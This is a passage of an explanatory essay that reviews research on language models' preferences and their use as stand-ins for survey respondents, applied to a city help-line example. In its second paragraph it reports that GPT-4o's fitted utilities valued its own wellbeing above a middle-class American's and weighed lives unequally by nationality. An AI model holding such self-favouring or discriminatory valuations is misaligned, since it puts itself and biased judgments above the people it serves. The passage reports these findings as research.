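In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how consistent language models' preferences are. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, from a list of 500 and asked which state of the world each model would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted utilities to the answers. They then added gambles to the list and compared each gamble's fitted utility with the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. The two were closer in more capable models. This also held when the models had to infer the probabilities, as with the candidates in a future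 election.

No human answered these questions, so the study doesn't test whether models can predict human gamble answers. The study also shows why consistent choices aren't enough. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's.

Later tests also found fairly consistent choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models and correctly predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing, but it also reported a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models largely satisfied its measures of the axioms, although some models favoured one label when the two options were identical.

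### Whether models can predict people's choices

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5.4 with a broadly representative sample of Americans. Everyone read pairs of life stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The lives differed in income, age at death, hardship at work and other features. The analysis covered 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. The researchers questioned the model before publishing the human results, so it could not have memorised them.

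Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4's choice correlated more strongly with a person's, at 0.33 when the model answered immediately and 0.36 when it reasoned first. This is partly because the model is more consistent. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, their two answers had a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.83 for GPT-5.4 without reasoning. After allowing for such noise, the researchers estimate that the model identified the majority's true preference in 86% of pairs without reasoning and 92% with it.

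GPT-5.4 also came fairly close to matching the strength of people's preferences. Without reasoning, the amount of income its answers traded for a longer life or an easier job was within 50% of the human figures. With reasoning, it predicted people's choices better, but its trade-offs were less accurate, differing from the human figures by 50% to 150%.

These results are impressive, but the study doesn't test gamble answers either, because Abdel Haq and colleagues designed the stories so that nobody would have to judge probabilities. Two other studies do test gamble answers, with less encouraging results.

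*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's and o1-mini's answers to questions about money gambles with those of 1,307 people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. The researchers told the models each person's city, age, gender, education and income, and asked them to answer in that person's place. Both models were more cautious than the people, and for Hong Kong and Nanjing their answers were further from the people's in Chinese than in English. The researchers also told the models to compare expected income with potential risks, which may have affected how cautious they were.

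Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 Americans. Among the leading models, the highest correlation with people's choices was 0.42. Models that reason before answering mostly picked the option with the higher average payoff. Their choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with that rule, compared with only 0.14 for people's choices. The gambles were variations on three pairs, which probably emphasised the ways in which people depart from the rule. Newer models may also match people more closely. Still, Song's models were too cautious and Ge's reasoning models were close to risk-neutral, so no single adjustment would turn a model's answers into a person's.

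A model without human distortions may predict people's answers poorly. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, took stated probabilities almost at face value and showed little loss aversion. Suppose that human staff are worth 0.51 to Ana, as the corrected figure for the help line implied. A stand-in that knew this and had no distortions would answer 0.51, but Ana says 0.80. Without asking her, we couldn't tell whether the stand-in had found her true value or was wrong about her.

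### What a stand-in can and can't do

Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest using models to pilot surveys, which seems sensible. Before interviewing any callers, the city could ask a model how it interprets each description of the help line, and look for readings the designer didn't intend. The city could also find questions whose answers hardly change when an important feature changes. It should ask everything in both orders, because GPT-5.4 without reasoning had an order effect about five times as large as people's, in the opposite direction.

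The city shouldn't use a model to decide how many callers to interview, because models repeat their answers more consistently than people do and the sample would come out too small. Asking a model to play different characters may not produce realistic variety in the answers either. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it refused almost every gamble, whatever the payoff.

A model also cannot replace someone like Cleo, who disagrees with most other callers. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that, on average, a fifth of people truly prefer the life that the majority would reject. Giving GPT-5.4 each person's demographic details and answers about attitudes, including to risk, did not meaningfully improve its predictions.

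A model also hasn't lived with any of the arrangements. It may have learned about automated phone lines from many callers' accounts, but that knowledge is secondhand at best. Callers who gave up may have left few accounts, and a new system will have none. A model's answers can't show that residents accept a risk, and the model may have its own leanings about how widely a city should use AI.

If the city still wants to use a model as a stand-in for callers on some questions, it should first interview a random sample of callers and withhold their answers from the model. It can then compare the model's indifference probabilities with the callers' within groups such as older people and people who stammer. A close match would justify using the model for similar questions about the same arrangements, but not for an arrangement that no caller has tried.
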